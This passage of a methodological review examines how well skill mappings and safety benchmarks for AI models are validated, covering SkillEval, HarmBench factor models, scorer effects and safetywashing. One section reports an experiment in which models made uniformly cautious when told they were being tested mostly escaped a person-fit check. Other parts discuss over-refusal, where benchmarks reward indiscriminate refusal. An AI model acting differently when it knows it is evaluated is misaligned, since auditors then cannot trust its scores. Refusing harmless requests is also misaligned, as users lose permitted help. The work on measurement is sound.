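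*Beyond Scores* used a language model to propose abilities for each item, and experts revised the whole list. The list has 22 kinds of knowledge, such as number theory, and 13 kinds of thinking, such as diagnosing errors. A language model then linked the items to these abilities, and experts checked a random 10% of its work.

### Checking the labels by hand

Three people with master's degrees in engineering checked 780 of SkillEval's skill assignments, up to ten for each skill. They judged whether each question required the assigned skill. A majority of the three accepted 652 assignments, or 83.6%, and the average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.715, which is fairly good agreement.

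This check can find superfluous skills but not omitted ones, because the raters looked only at entries that were 1. If the same share of 1s were wrong throughout the table, about 2,300 of the roughly 13,900 would be superfluous. The average row has more than 98 unchecked 0s, and if 1% of those were wrong, the average item would have about one omitted skill.

The acceptance rate may also make the table look more accurate than it is. The raters saw revised, more descriptive names, so their verdicts may not apply to a label like "Quadratic Formula". An engineer may also struggle to tell what a graduate-level organic chemistry question requires.

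The labels also depend on what the labeller sees. SkillEval relabelled 2,470 MATH and GPQA items and measured the overlap between two sets of labels as the number of words they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two runs that used only the questions had an overlap of 0.73, but the overlap fell to 0.37 when one run also used the reference solutions. For two labels of ten words each, these figures correspond to about eight and five shared words.

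Different words can describe the same skill, so the resulting Q-matrices would probably agree better than the wording does. Still, seeing the solution clearly changed which skills the language model named. Another language model compared the two kinds of label on 600 items and chose consistently on 357 of them. Those choices were evenly split overall, but favoured the question-only labels on MATH (59%) and the labels made with solutions on GPQA (61%). Solutions may have helped on GPQA because the steps of a hard science problem are difficult to guess from the question alone. However, a reference solution shows only one way to solve a problem, and an AI model may use another.

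### Why a wrong mapping can look reliable

SkillEval's estimates correlate at 0.96 between training runs, but a wrong Q-matrix could give equally repeatable estimates. If someone sorted the items into 100 groups by the last two digits of their serial numbers and named each group after a skill, every run would still estimate each "skill" from the same items and answers. The profiles would probably be about as stable, even though they would mostly measure overall ability.

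The main validity test in *Beyond Scores* has a similar weakness. For each ability, Zhang and colleagues compared the AI models' estimated levels with their accuracy on the items linked to that ability. The rank correlation was above 0.7 on at least two of the three benchmarks for 18 of the 35 abilities, and on all three for nine. However, the estimates are based on the same answers and the same Q-matrix as the accuracy scores, so items grouped by serial number would tend to pass too. The weak correlations were mostly for abilities with fewer than ten items. The test therefore can't show whether items require the ability they are linked to, though it may show whether an ability has enough items.

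SkillEval's corresponding test is better because it relies on items whose answers were not used in training. Within each AI model, the correlation across skills between estimated skill level and accuracy on new items averaged 0.73. Part of this correlation could arise because some skills have easier items, on which AI models usually do better.

### Predicting answers to new items

A correct Q-matrix should usually predict new answers better than an incorrect one that is otherwise identical. Prediction is therefore a more demanding test, but its value depends on what the Q-matrix is compared with.

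Zhang and colleagues report an average AUC above 0.81 for new items from the same benchmark, and between 0.77 and 0.81 for items from a different one. (AUC measures how well the predictions rank correct answers above wrong ones.) Two of their baselines could only score 0.5, the same as guessing, because the researchers calculated AUC separately for each AI model and both baselines gave a model the same chance of success on every new item. The first baseline predicted every answer from the AI model's overall accuracy. The second was an item response model with one ability, in which the researchers gave every new item the same default difficulty.

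The paper's own method could rank the items because it was given labels for the abilities each one supposedly required. Its success shows that the labels help predict which items are hard, but a label such as "contains an integral" might predict difficulty just as well without naming any ability. Keeping the labels but giving every AI model the same average profile could test whether the individual profiles matter.

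SkillEval includes a similar comparison, using 200 AI models left out of training. With the same average profile for every model, the average AUC for predicting single answers was 0.682. Estimating a separate profile for each model from 7,618 answers raised it only to 0.693, so almost all of the success at predicting single answers came from information about the items. The separate profiles did help to predict total scores, reducing the average error on a benchmark score from 9.5 percentage points to 4.2.

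Varying the number of skills from 50 to 500 also hardly changed SkillEval's AUC on new items, which stayed between 0.716 and 0.721. Predictive accuracy therefore gives almost no reason to choose between the skill lists. But at least some of them must describe the items badly at the level of detail an audit needs, because the finer lists split skills that the coarser lists treat as one.

IRTNet, which has no named skills, predicted answers to new items better than SkillEval did, with an AUC of about 0.75 against 0.72. This is partly because SkillEval's prediction for an item can use only the skills that the Q-matrix lists for that item. SkillEval compares the AI model's level on each listed skill with the item's difficulty on that skill, and a small neural network turns these comparisons into a probability of success.

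When SkillEval chose an AI model for each new question, the chosen models answered 65.7% correctly, compared with 61.6% for the strongest single model, 63.1% for IRTNet's choices, and 62.1% for a method that looked up which models had solved the ten most similar questions. The skill profiles are evidently useful for this purpose, but they may be useful only because they group items that the same AI models tend to solve, even if the groups' skill labels are wrong.

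### Removing overall ability

AI models that do well on one task tend to do well on others, so even an arbitrary group of items predicts performance on other groups to some extent. Kearns found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The correlation was still 0.48 after correcting for the AI models' parameter counts. In a standard factor analysis, which explains many correlated scores by a few underlying factors, a single factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation.

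Kearns argues that this dominant factor mostly reflects size. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores along an S-shaped curve. The two largest factors in this model explained 41% and 36% of the shared variation, so neither dominated. But a version with the curve and without size gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%. The lack of a dominant factor therefore seems to come from the curve rather than from including size.

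The structured model also predicted scores on a new subtask somewhat better than a method based on principal components, another way of summarising correlated scores. Its error was lower on 12 of 19 subtasks, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of that difference came from one subtask on ordering events in time.

Kearns interpreted the factors after fitting them. The largest factor is most strongly related to tasks such as counting objects, understanding dates and recommending films, which are hard to explain by a single skill. Stating in advance which capability each task requires would be a stricter test, as Kearns acknowledges.

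According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac tried this with an earlier version of the leaderboard, assigning its tasks to categories from research on human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They found no acceptable fit for any model that divided the tasks this way. A model with one general factor and one mixed factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge did fit. The response data were therefore evidence against the skill names, although the categories were much broader than the skills in most Q-matrices.

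SkillEval's most informative control applies the same idea to its 100 skills. For each of the 41 skills with at least ten new items, the researchers calculated the correlation across AI models between the estimated skill and accuracy on its new items, after removing what overall accuracy could predict. For comparison, they also calculated the correlations after shuffling the new items among the skills within each benchmark. They then repeated the analysis after removing what accuracy on each benchmark could predict, and again after removing what accuracy on each of 38 subtasks could predict. The table gives the average correlations.

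| Removed first | Real assignments | Shuffled assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of the 38 subtasks | 0.021 | Not reported |

Most of the first correlation remains when the items belong to the wrong skills, as long as they come from the right benchmarks. An estimate labelled "word count constraints", for example, may predict success on IFEval's word-count items partly because it reflects how good an AI model is at IFEval in general. The second row shows that the skill assignments contain some further information, but nearly all of it is lost once the researchers account for the benchmarks' own subtasks, which long predate GPT-4o-mini's labels.

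With this control, the answers provide almost no evidence that the 100 skills are better than the existing subtask headings. GPT-4o-mini was given those headings when it wrote the labels and may have largely rephrased them. The skill names could still be right. If a subtask consists of liar puzzles and a skill covers the same puzzles, controlling for accuracy on the subtask also removes the skill. Accuracy on as few as ten items is also noisy, which weakens all these correlations.

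In SkillEval's control, the skill estimates still came from the original Q-matrix. A more direct test would retrain the whole statistical model with a shuffled Q-matrix and measure how much worse its predictions become.

### Letting the answers revise the table

Liu and colleagues used the answers to change the Q-matrix itself. Their algorithm fits the DINA model by repeating three steps. It draws a skill profile for each AI model based on the current Q-matrix, draws a new value for each entry in the Q-matrix, and updates each item's slip and guess rates. For an entry q, the second step uses

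log-odds that q is 1 = (log-likelihood with q = 1) − (log-likelihood with q = 0) + prior

The researchers gave each entry in the reference table, which came from the text groups, a 90% chance of being right. The prior is therefore ln 9, or about 2.2, if the reference entry is 1, and −2.2 if it is 0. A change to an entry becomes more likely than not only if the answers favour it by more than 9 to 1.

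With 2,765 AI models, an average log-likelihood gain of 0.0008 per AI model meets that threshold, so a very slight improvement in fit can add a skill. The calculation also treats variants of the same base model as independent observations, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The researchers first tested the algorithm on simulated data with up to 30 skills and 2,000 items. They replaced a random 10% of the true table's entries with coin flips, which makes about 5% of all entries wrong. The results below are for the hardest setting, with 30 skills and slip and guess rates of 0.3. "Trust" is the prior chance that each reference entry is right.

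| Items | Test-takers | Trust | Entries right | Whole rows right | Whole skill profiles right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 60% | 95.5% | 86.0% | 51.0% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 90% | 99.8% | 96.6% | 58.1% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 61.2% |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% |

In the first line, the share of correct entries was barely higher than the damaged table's 95%. The remaining errors were in 14% of the rows, with nearly ten in each, so the algorithm repaired most rows but made a few much worse. Adding test-takers fixed the table but improved the profiles much less, because the profiles needed more items.

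The results are impressive for such large tables, and the largest simulations took only about seven minutes each. But the planted errors were random, whereas a table that starts with one skill per item omits skills systematically. The simulated test-takers also followed the DINA model exactly, and the algorithm was given the correct number of skills.

The MATH data were also noisier than the simulated data. The average slip rate, the chance that an AI model with all the required skills fails an item, was most likely 0.53. The paper's notation leaves this slightly ambiguous because it first defines c as such a model's chance of success, then gives the average "slipping" parameter as c = 0.53. This parameter is higher for harder items (its correlation with accuracy on the item is −0.88), as expected of a slip rate, while a chance of success would be lower. If 0.53 is the chance of success,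 the slip rate is 0.47.

Either way, AI models that supposedly have every required skill fail about half the time. The table may omit many skills, which would inflate the slip rate. Or treating each skill as yes-or-no may be too crude for these problems, since an AI model that can solve most equations may still fail the hardest ones. The average guess rate was 0.15, which is quite high for problems without answer options. Superfluous skills in the table could explain part of it.

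Before the analysis, the researchers removed 421 of the 1,324 items, along with many of the AI models, because their accuracy was below 5%. Items that almost no model solves provide little information about how skills are distributed. But these items are often the most interesting for measuring dangerous capabilities, and this method can't be used to check their labels.

### Which revisions made sense

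The researchers report that the answers supported the reference table in some cases, added skills in others and replaced the original skill in a few. By a count of the 45 selected items that the paper prints in full, 14 kept the same skills, 29 gained at least one and two lost their original skill. The selection was not random, so these proportions may not hold for the other items.

One of the additions is easy to follow. The item asks for the smallest distance, a, between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9, and wants the value of a². The square of the distance from the origin to a point on the curve is

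x² + (½x² − 9)² = ¼[(x² − 16)² + 68]

This is smallest when x² = 16, so a² is 17. The reference table listed only "Range of Functions", but the answers also included "Solve Equations". That addition is plausible because the solver has to find where (x² − 16)² equals zero.

The algorithm made the same addition to 13 other items in the sample, including one about dice and one about palindromes. Hard mathematics problems may involve equations that often, or the "Solve Equations" column may mostly track overall ability, in which case adding it would improve the fit of almost any item.

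In another case, the algorithm used the answers to partly correct a clear mistake. An item about the areas of concentric circles was originally labeled only with "Triangle Inequality". The algorithm added "Circles and Angles", which the item obviously involves, but did not remove the superfluous original label.

Other added labels make little sense. An item asking for the sum of the odd integers between 500 and 700 was given the label "Game Theory with Integers". An item on a system of three linear equations ended up with seven skill labels, including "Word Problem with Percentage", and under the DINA model an AI model would need all seven skills to solve it. Liu and colleagues themselves call some of the added labels noise on at least five of the 45 items.

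The paper judges some other added labels more generously. One problem involves applying a simple function 2,005 times and finding how often the result is ½. Based on the answers, the algorithm added the label "Circles and Angles", which the paper calls "a sophisticated refinement" because the function has a deep mathematical connection to rotation. The printed solution uses no circles or angles. People who already know that the data support a label can often find a reason for it. The added labels would be more convincing if experts could tell them from randomly chosen ones without knowing which were which.

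### Testing what a skill name means

AI models' answers can show that items under one label do not belong together, or that a skill listed for an item makes no difference to success on it. SkillEval uses two items to show how informative the answers to a single item can be. One, from BIG-Bench Hard, is about people trading books, and the other, from IFEval, involves a word limit and a dialogue in Urdu. The table shows how often models with different estimated skills solved each item.

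| Item | Both skills | First skill only | Second skill only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book trading: tracking events, tracking objects | 74% | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| IFEval item: word limits, Urdu dialogue | 93% | 97% | 42% | 12% |

AI models usually need both skills to get the first item right, roughly as its row in the Q-matrix implies. On the second item, knowing Urdu gives no advantage to AI models that can already handle word limits, so an auditor would have good reason to question whether the item requires Urdu. Neither result shows that the skills are named correctly.

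An ability's name is easier to test when it applies to more than one benchmark. If "number theory" means the same thing in two benchmarks, AI models that are strong at it in one should be strong at it in the other. In *Beyond Scores*, 19 abilities had more than ten items in each of the three benchmarks, and the typical rank correlation between estimates of the same ability from different benchmarks was 0.66. This is encouraging, but overall ability could produce a similar correlation between different abilities, such as number theory in one benchmark and geometry in another. The comparison pairs each ability only with itself, so it can't rule this out. The evidence for the names would be much stronger if matching abilities correlated more highly across benchmarks than different ones.

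SkillEval also ran a harder version of this test, training only on MATH, BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA. Its predictions for MuSR and IFEval together had an AUC of 0.469, slightly worse than guessing. The AI models it chose for IFEval questions answered 41% correctly, compared with 44% for random choices and 73% for the strongest single AI model. In IFEval, 77% of the items involved only skills that also had items in the training data, so the same skill name may cover different abilities in different benchmarks. The difficulty estimates could also have caused the failure, because SkillEval derives them from an item's text and they may not work for an unfamiliar kind of question.

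The evidence for telling two skills apart sometimes comes from very few AI models. SkillEval estimates that 55 AI models have mastered the combinatorics of dice rolls, and that all but three of them have also mastered divisibility rules for factorials. An auditor checking whether a dice problem also requires divisibility rules would get most of the useful evidence from those three models.

Researchers could create the missing skill profiles by training models on specific skills. For example, they could train an AI model on divisibility problems and check whether it improved more on items labeled as divisibility than on other items. SkillEval suggests such experiments to test whether one skill is a prerequisite for another, but does not run them.

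## What response data show about safety benchmarks

Most safety benchmarks test how an AI model behaves, for example whether it refuses to help with a crime. People often read the score as a measure of one attribute, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. This assumes a Q-matrix with one column and a 1 in every row. Several research teams tested such assumptions in 2026. None fitted a cognitive diagnosis model, but their factor models and correlations also show which items or benchmarks can be grouped together.

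### Does HarmBench measure one tendency?

HarmBench is a collection of harmful requests, and an AI model passes an item by refusing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single tendency to refuse could explain how 81 AI models responded to 398 HarmBench items. The responses came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard hosted by Stanford. The average pass rate on HarmBench was 67%. Three other datasets on the leaderboard also seem to target refusal, but their average pass rates of 92–94% leave too little variation to analyse.

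The 398 items include 199 direct requests ("standard" items), 99 requests placed in a longer scenario ("contextual" items) and 100 requests for copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues fitted several item response models to 80% of the responses and predicted the other 20%. They measured the quality of the predictions by log-loss:

log-loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the statistical model assigned to what the AI model actually did. Lower values are better.

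| Statistical model | Dimensions | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every item has the same discrimination | 1 | 0.330 |
| Each item has its own discrimination | 1 | 0.470 |
| Each item has its own discrimination and a minimum pass rate | 1 | 0.322 |
| Every item may draw on every dimension | 2 to 10 | 0.282–0.287 |
| Standard, contextual and copyright items have separate factors | 3 | 0.258 |
| Seven harm topics have separate factors | 7 | 0.255 |

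The three-factor model had a log-loss of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best one-dimensional model. The typical probability assigned to the actual outcome was about 77% with the three-factor model and 72% with the one-dimensional model. The three-factor model did better in all five random divisions of the data.

The figure of 0.470 probably overstates the evidence against a single dimension. A model that lets discrimination vary should fit the training data at least as well as one that holds it constant, but the paper's fit statistics imply that the varying model fit much worse. The fitting procedure probably failed to find a good solution, so 0.322 is the fairer comparison.

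In the three-factor model, the standard and contextual factors correlated at 0.785. The copyright factor correlated at only 0.451 with the standard factor and 0.603 with the contextual factor. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what an AI model memorised in training. A model that never memorised a book can't recite it, so it may pass the item without judging the request harmful.

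To test whether the copyright items explained the whole result, the researchers removed them and compared a one-dimensional model with one that had separate standard and contextual factors. The two-factor model lowered log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, again in all five divisions. The gain is small, since the typical probability assigned to the observed response rose only from about 75% to 76%, and the one-dimensional model was of a kind that had fitted badly before. Stewart and colleagues say the gain does not establish two distinct attributes. The responses therefore strongly support a separate column for copyright, but they provide much weaker evidence about how to divide the other 298 items.

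### Matched models from different developers

An item shows differential item functioning if test-takers from two groups with the same estimated ability have different chances of passing it. For example, a wordy mathematics question may be harder for students who are still learning English than for native speakers who are equally good at mathematics. The Q-matrix may omit reading English, a skill that the item requires and on which the groups differ.

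Stewart and colleagues looked for such items by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and compared developers within each band. Here are invented results for one item:

| Ability band | OpenAI: pass / fail | Anthropic: pass / fail |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 / 3 | 1 / 2 |
| Middle | 6 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| High | 7 / 0 | 3 / 1 |

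The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

α = Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N)

In each band, A and B are the numbers of OpenAI models that pass and fail, C and D are the corresponding numbers for Anthropic models, and N is the total. The ratio is 1 if developer makes no difference. In this example it is about 5.2, so the odds of passing are about five times as high for an OpenAI model as for an Anthropic model in the same band.

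With so few models, large ratios can arise by chance. The researchers therefore simulated 5,000 response matrices in which developer had no effect, and flagged an item only if its ratio was more extreme than the largest one in 95% of the simulations. When they matched models on overall ability, they flagged 13 items. When they scored standard, contextual and copyright items separately, only one flag remained. A second method, based on logistic regression, flagged 17 items with overall matching and two with separate scoring.

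The same test flagged no items when it compared closed models with open-weight ones, although the closed models passed 78% of items and the open-weight ones 51%. A large difference in average scores can therefore occur without differential item functioning.

A missing column would produce this fall from 13 flags to one. Suppose one developer trains its models to be strict about copyright and lenient about other requests, while another does the opposite. Models with the same overall score would then differ on copyright items, but that difference would disappear among models with the same copyright score. However, the separate scores are calculated from the same items being tested, so they can hide real differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues therefore don't conclude that there are no such differences.

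Some differences probably remain. A looser cut-off should flag about 5% of the 398 items by chance, or 20, but the number of items it flagged fell only from 94 to 50. When the researchers scored the seven harm topics separately, the stricter test still flagged two cybercrime items.

The study has other limits. The AI models are a convenience sample, and models from one developer share training methods, so their results are not independent. Two AI judges scored every response, and an item counted as a pass only if both gave it full marks. A different cut-off, or HarmBench's original scoring method, might change the pattern of results. The newest models in the sample date from late 2025.

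### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for structure across benchmarks instead of within one. They collected responses from up to 192 AI models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 items and estimated a single ability for each model on each benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis of these abilities for the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%.

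| Factor, as the paper names it | Benchmarks | What each benchmark is meant to test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | Refusing harmful requests |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers |
| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | Handling harm that depends on context |
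| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests |

Five of the eight benchmarks are supposed to test refusal of harmful requests, but they are spread across all three factors. Do-Not-Answer groups with TruthfulQA, although a tendency to refuse does not obviously make a model truthful. The truthfulness factor is almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (r = 0.01).

AdvBench and Health-ORSC may share a factor because of how the researchers scored them. They are the only two benchmarks in the set scored by string matching, which checks a response for particular wording. If some models refuse in words that the matching misses, they will do badly on both benchmarks whatever the requests are about. "Contextual harm" could then be the wrong name for the factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the factor names summaries, "not necessarily validated constructs".

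The number of factors is also uncertain. When the researchers fitted models directly to the items, predictions for new AI models improved a lot with a second dimension, less with a third and little with a fourth. The two-dimensional model had the best BIC. The researchers firmly conclude that there are at least two factors, but they can't determine whether there are two or three.

The refusal factor shows that benchmarks such as HarmBench don't test whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Models that do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model that refused everything would pass every HarmBench item without being able to make this distinction. Someone who reads the score as a measure of that ability is adding a superfluous skill to the implied Q-matrix.

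All such analyses assume that AI models answer test items as they would answer ordinary users. To test whether exceptions can be detected, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They then applied a person-fit statistic, which detects improbable patterns such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. At a setting that wrongly flags 10% of normal models, it caught 90% of runs in which the model was extra cautious only in its weakest harm category, but only 35% of runs in which it was extra cautious on every item.

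A model that becomes uniformly cautious during tests looks much like a model that is always strict. The researchers could detect most of these cases by comparing the results with earlier estimates of the model's ability, but an auditor testing a model for the first time has no earlier estimates.

### Shared labels and shared formats

Two benchmarks that measure the same attribute should rank AI models similarly, which psychologists call convergent validity. They also expect tests of different attributes to agree less, which is called discriminant validity. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 AI models. They gave each benchmark one of 11 labels, based on what its creators said it measured. They then dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose scores depended too much on answer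 format.

Benchmarks with the same capability label, such as reasoning or knowledge, usually ranked models similarly. But reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another, so those labels had little discriminant validity. The main problem with safety benchmarks was low convergent validity, as those with the same label often ranked models differently. The average correlation between two benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower for safety than for capability, and many pairs that shared the label "refusal", "bias" or "safety detection" had correlations near or below zero.

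The item-level results were similar. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers compared predictions based on one shared ability with those based on two separate abilities. When both benchmarks had the same label, using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.012 for capability benchmarks and by 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The gain was 0.062 for pairs that combined a refusal benchmark with an over-refusal benchmark (one that tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests), so those two labels do seem to mark a real distinction.

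Several bias benchmarks report separate scores for race and gender. The correlation between race and gender scores from the same benchmark was, on average, 0.72 higher than the correlation between two benchmarks' scores for the same category. A model's "gender bias" score therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

Desai and colleagues also report that shared scoring by an AI judge predicts agreement between benchmarks better than a shared label (reasoning, comprehension or refusal) does. However, the paper lists AI judges as scoring all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so scoring method and label almost coincide. The evidence for separating them comes largely from the one exception, a multiple-choice refusal benchmark that clusters with other multiple-choice tests, so a different set of benchmarks might give a different result.

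The researchers tested whether a different label would fit individual benchmarks better. BBQ, a bias benchmark, asks questions about short social situations. In one example, a man and a woman often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The passage doesn't include this information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might fail because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlations with reasoning benchmarks were 0.15 stronger than its correlations with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

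This is good evidence that BBQ accuracy does not belong with the other bias scores. It is weaker evidence that "reasoning" is the right label, because the bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that many other categories might also have fit better than bias. The analysis also did not control for models' overall ability, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. How BBQ accuracy is classified matters in practice because it was the only bias benchmark from their set that developers reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

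Refusals can also distort tests of knowledge. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and the study counted those refusals as wrong answers. Under that rule, getting an item right depends on the model's willingness to answer as well as its knowledge.

The main patterns don't seem to come from old or weak models. Desai and colleagues repeated nine of their tests separately on models released before October 2024 and on later ones. Eight results held in both groups, and the ninth was in the same direction but less certain in the smaller samples.

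### The same responses under different scorers

A study can separate the effects of questions and scoring methods more cleanly by applying every scoring method to every set of questions. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) did this in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* with five harm benchmarks, each with its own prompts and scorer. They had 13 open models answer each prompt once, and every scorer judged the same responses.

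Here are the results for the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer taken from | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Gives some kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Gives a specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Complies in a way that violates policy | About 29% |
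| JailbreakBench | Contains specific harmful details | About 12% |

The StrongREJECT, HarmEval and HEx-PHI scorers all use GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so the differences between them must come from the instructions, scale or cut-off. The same prompt can measure reluctance to discuss a topic under one scoring rule and reluctance to give usable details under another. A Q-matrix row for a safety item should therefore describe the prompt together with its scoring rule.

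Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 0.155 compared with 0.099. They call this difference suggestive because it held for only eight of the 13 models and was barely significant. Gemma-2 always ranked among the three safest models, but one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine positions depending on the prompts and scorer.

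The researchers also compared harm categories, such as fraud and privacy, that appear in several benchmarks. They asked whether scores for the same category on different benchmarks agree more closely than scores for different categories on the same benchmark. The table gives average rank correlations for five of the ten categories.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
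|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm categories passed this test. The last three passed by less than 0.01, which could easily be chance with 13 models. The high correlations for fraud and malware may also be partly due to three models that had been deliberately altered to remove their tendency to refuse, since such models tend to look unsafe on any benchmark.

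The failures are more informative because their margins are so large. Researchers who read the most disputed responses found many borderline cases, such as explanations of how data breaches expose private information. Some scorers treat such an explanation as harmful, while others count a response as harmful only if it gives step-by-step instructions. A model's "privacy" score on one of these benchmarks is therefore of little use for predicting how it would do on another benchmark's privacy items.

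### Capability under a safety label

An earlier study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), tested whether safety scores simply rise with general capability. It gave each AI model a capability score, the first principal component of its results on tests such as MMLU and MATH, and calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of models matched the ranking by capability. The table shows some results for 26 chat models, with all scores arranged so that higher means safer.

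| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI systems on hard tasks | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Moral understanding | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| BBQ, when the passage gives the answer | Bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, when the passage does not | Bias | −0.37 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting misuse | −0.31 |
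| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated with general capability. Developers could therefore improve those scores by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

Later work supports the basic finding, but the effect looks smaller. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to other kinds of safety benchmark, but only by 0.04 on average. Their result for BBQ also fits the earlier one. They averaged accuracy over both kinds of BBQ question, including the kind Ren and colleagues found to track capability.

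The 2026 studies also show that a weak correlation with capability doesn't confirm that a benchmark measures what its label says. Refusal benchmarks generally passed the 2024 test, but they can reward indiscriminate refusal, and their scores can partly reflect memorisation or depend on the scorer. Ren and colleagues had themselves warned that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

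A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark's label is wrong, either. More capable AI models may be more truthful, in which case a valid test of truthfulness would track capability. To tell whether a test measures truthfulness or capability, researchers need models that differ in truthfulness but not in capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* included no capability tests, so it can't show which of these its "truthfulness" factor measures. The factor may partly reflect general capability, although that study scored written answers to TruthfulQA, whereas Ren and colleagues used multiple choice.

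### How factor models resemble a Q-matrix

In a confirmatory factor model, researchers specify in advance which factors each item depends on. The three-factor model of HarmBench is equivalent to a Q-matrix with 398 rows, three columns and a single 1 in each row. A 0 under "copyright" means the tested model's copyright factor has no direct effect on that item. The fixed zeros prevent the rotation problem described earlier, because rotating the axes would make direct requests depend on the copyright factor.

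One advantage of factor models for safety benchmarks is that their continuous factors describe a tendency such as strictness better than a present-or-absent label does. However, the HarmBench analysis is a weaker check of the mapping than a full Q-matrix validation would be.

It compared whole mappings but did not test whether any particular item belonged in another column. If ten of the standard items had behaved like contextual ones, the model would still have classed them as standard. The factor analysis of eight benchmarks is even coarser because it assigns whole benchmarks to factors and can't identify a mislabelled item within a benchmark.

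The HarmBench mapping also allows each item only one factor. Contextual items may well require two things: recognising harm in a long scenario and being willing to refuse. A Q-matrix could describe them like this:

| Item type | Willing to refuse | Recognises harm in a long text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 0 |
| Contextual | 1 | 1 |

In the factor model, this overlap would appear only as a correlation between the standard and contextual factors. The observed correlation of 0.785 could come from such a shared requirement or from developers training their models on both kinds of request. Researchers would need to fit the alternative mapping to see whether it predicts responses better. Under the DINA model, this mapping would have the identifiability problem described earlier, because no item requires the second skill alone. G-DINA could still work with this mapping if every skill profile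 occurs.

The existing comparison gives little reason to prefer one mapping of the non-copyright items over the other. The three-factor model groups them by the form of the request and the seven-factor model groups them by topic, but their log-losses were nearly the same (0.258 and 0.255). Refitting the models with the 298 items shuffled among the groups, as suggested earlier for SkillEval, would show whether either grouping does better than a random one.

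### When a composite score is still useful

A safety score may not need to measure one thing. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up ratings of five signs that need not be correlated. The total is useful because each sign matters to the baby's health, whether or not they reflect a single underlying attribute. Stewart and colleagues likewise accept that a composite score can rank models by overall safety.

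This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a multidimensional score is automatically worthless. But it changes what people can conclude from the score. Here are two invented AI models and their pass rates on HarmBench:

| | Standard | Contextual | Copyright | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 90% | 75% |

A company worried mainly about lawsuits over copied text should prefer model B, and one worried about a model helping with violent crime should probably prefer model A, but neither company could tell this from the overall score.

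A composite score also needs deliberately chosen weights. Copyright makes up a quarter of the HarmBench score only because a quarter of the items are about copyright. Similarly, a plain average of the eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* counts refusal several times, because several of them measure much the same thing.

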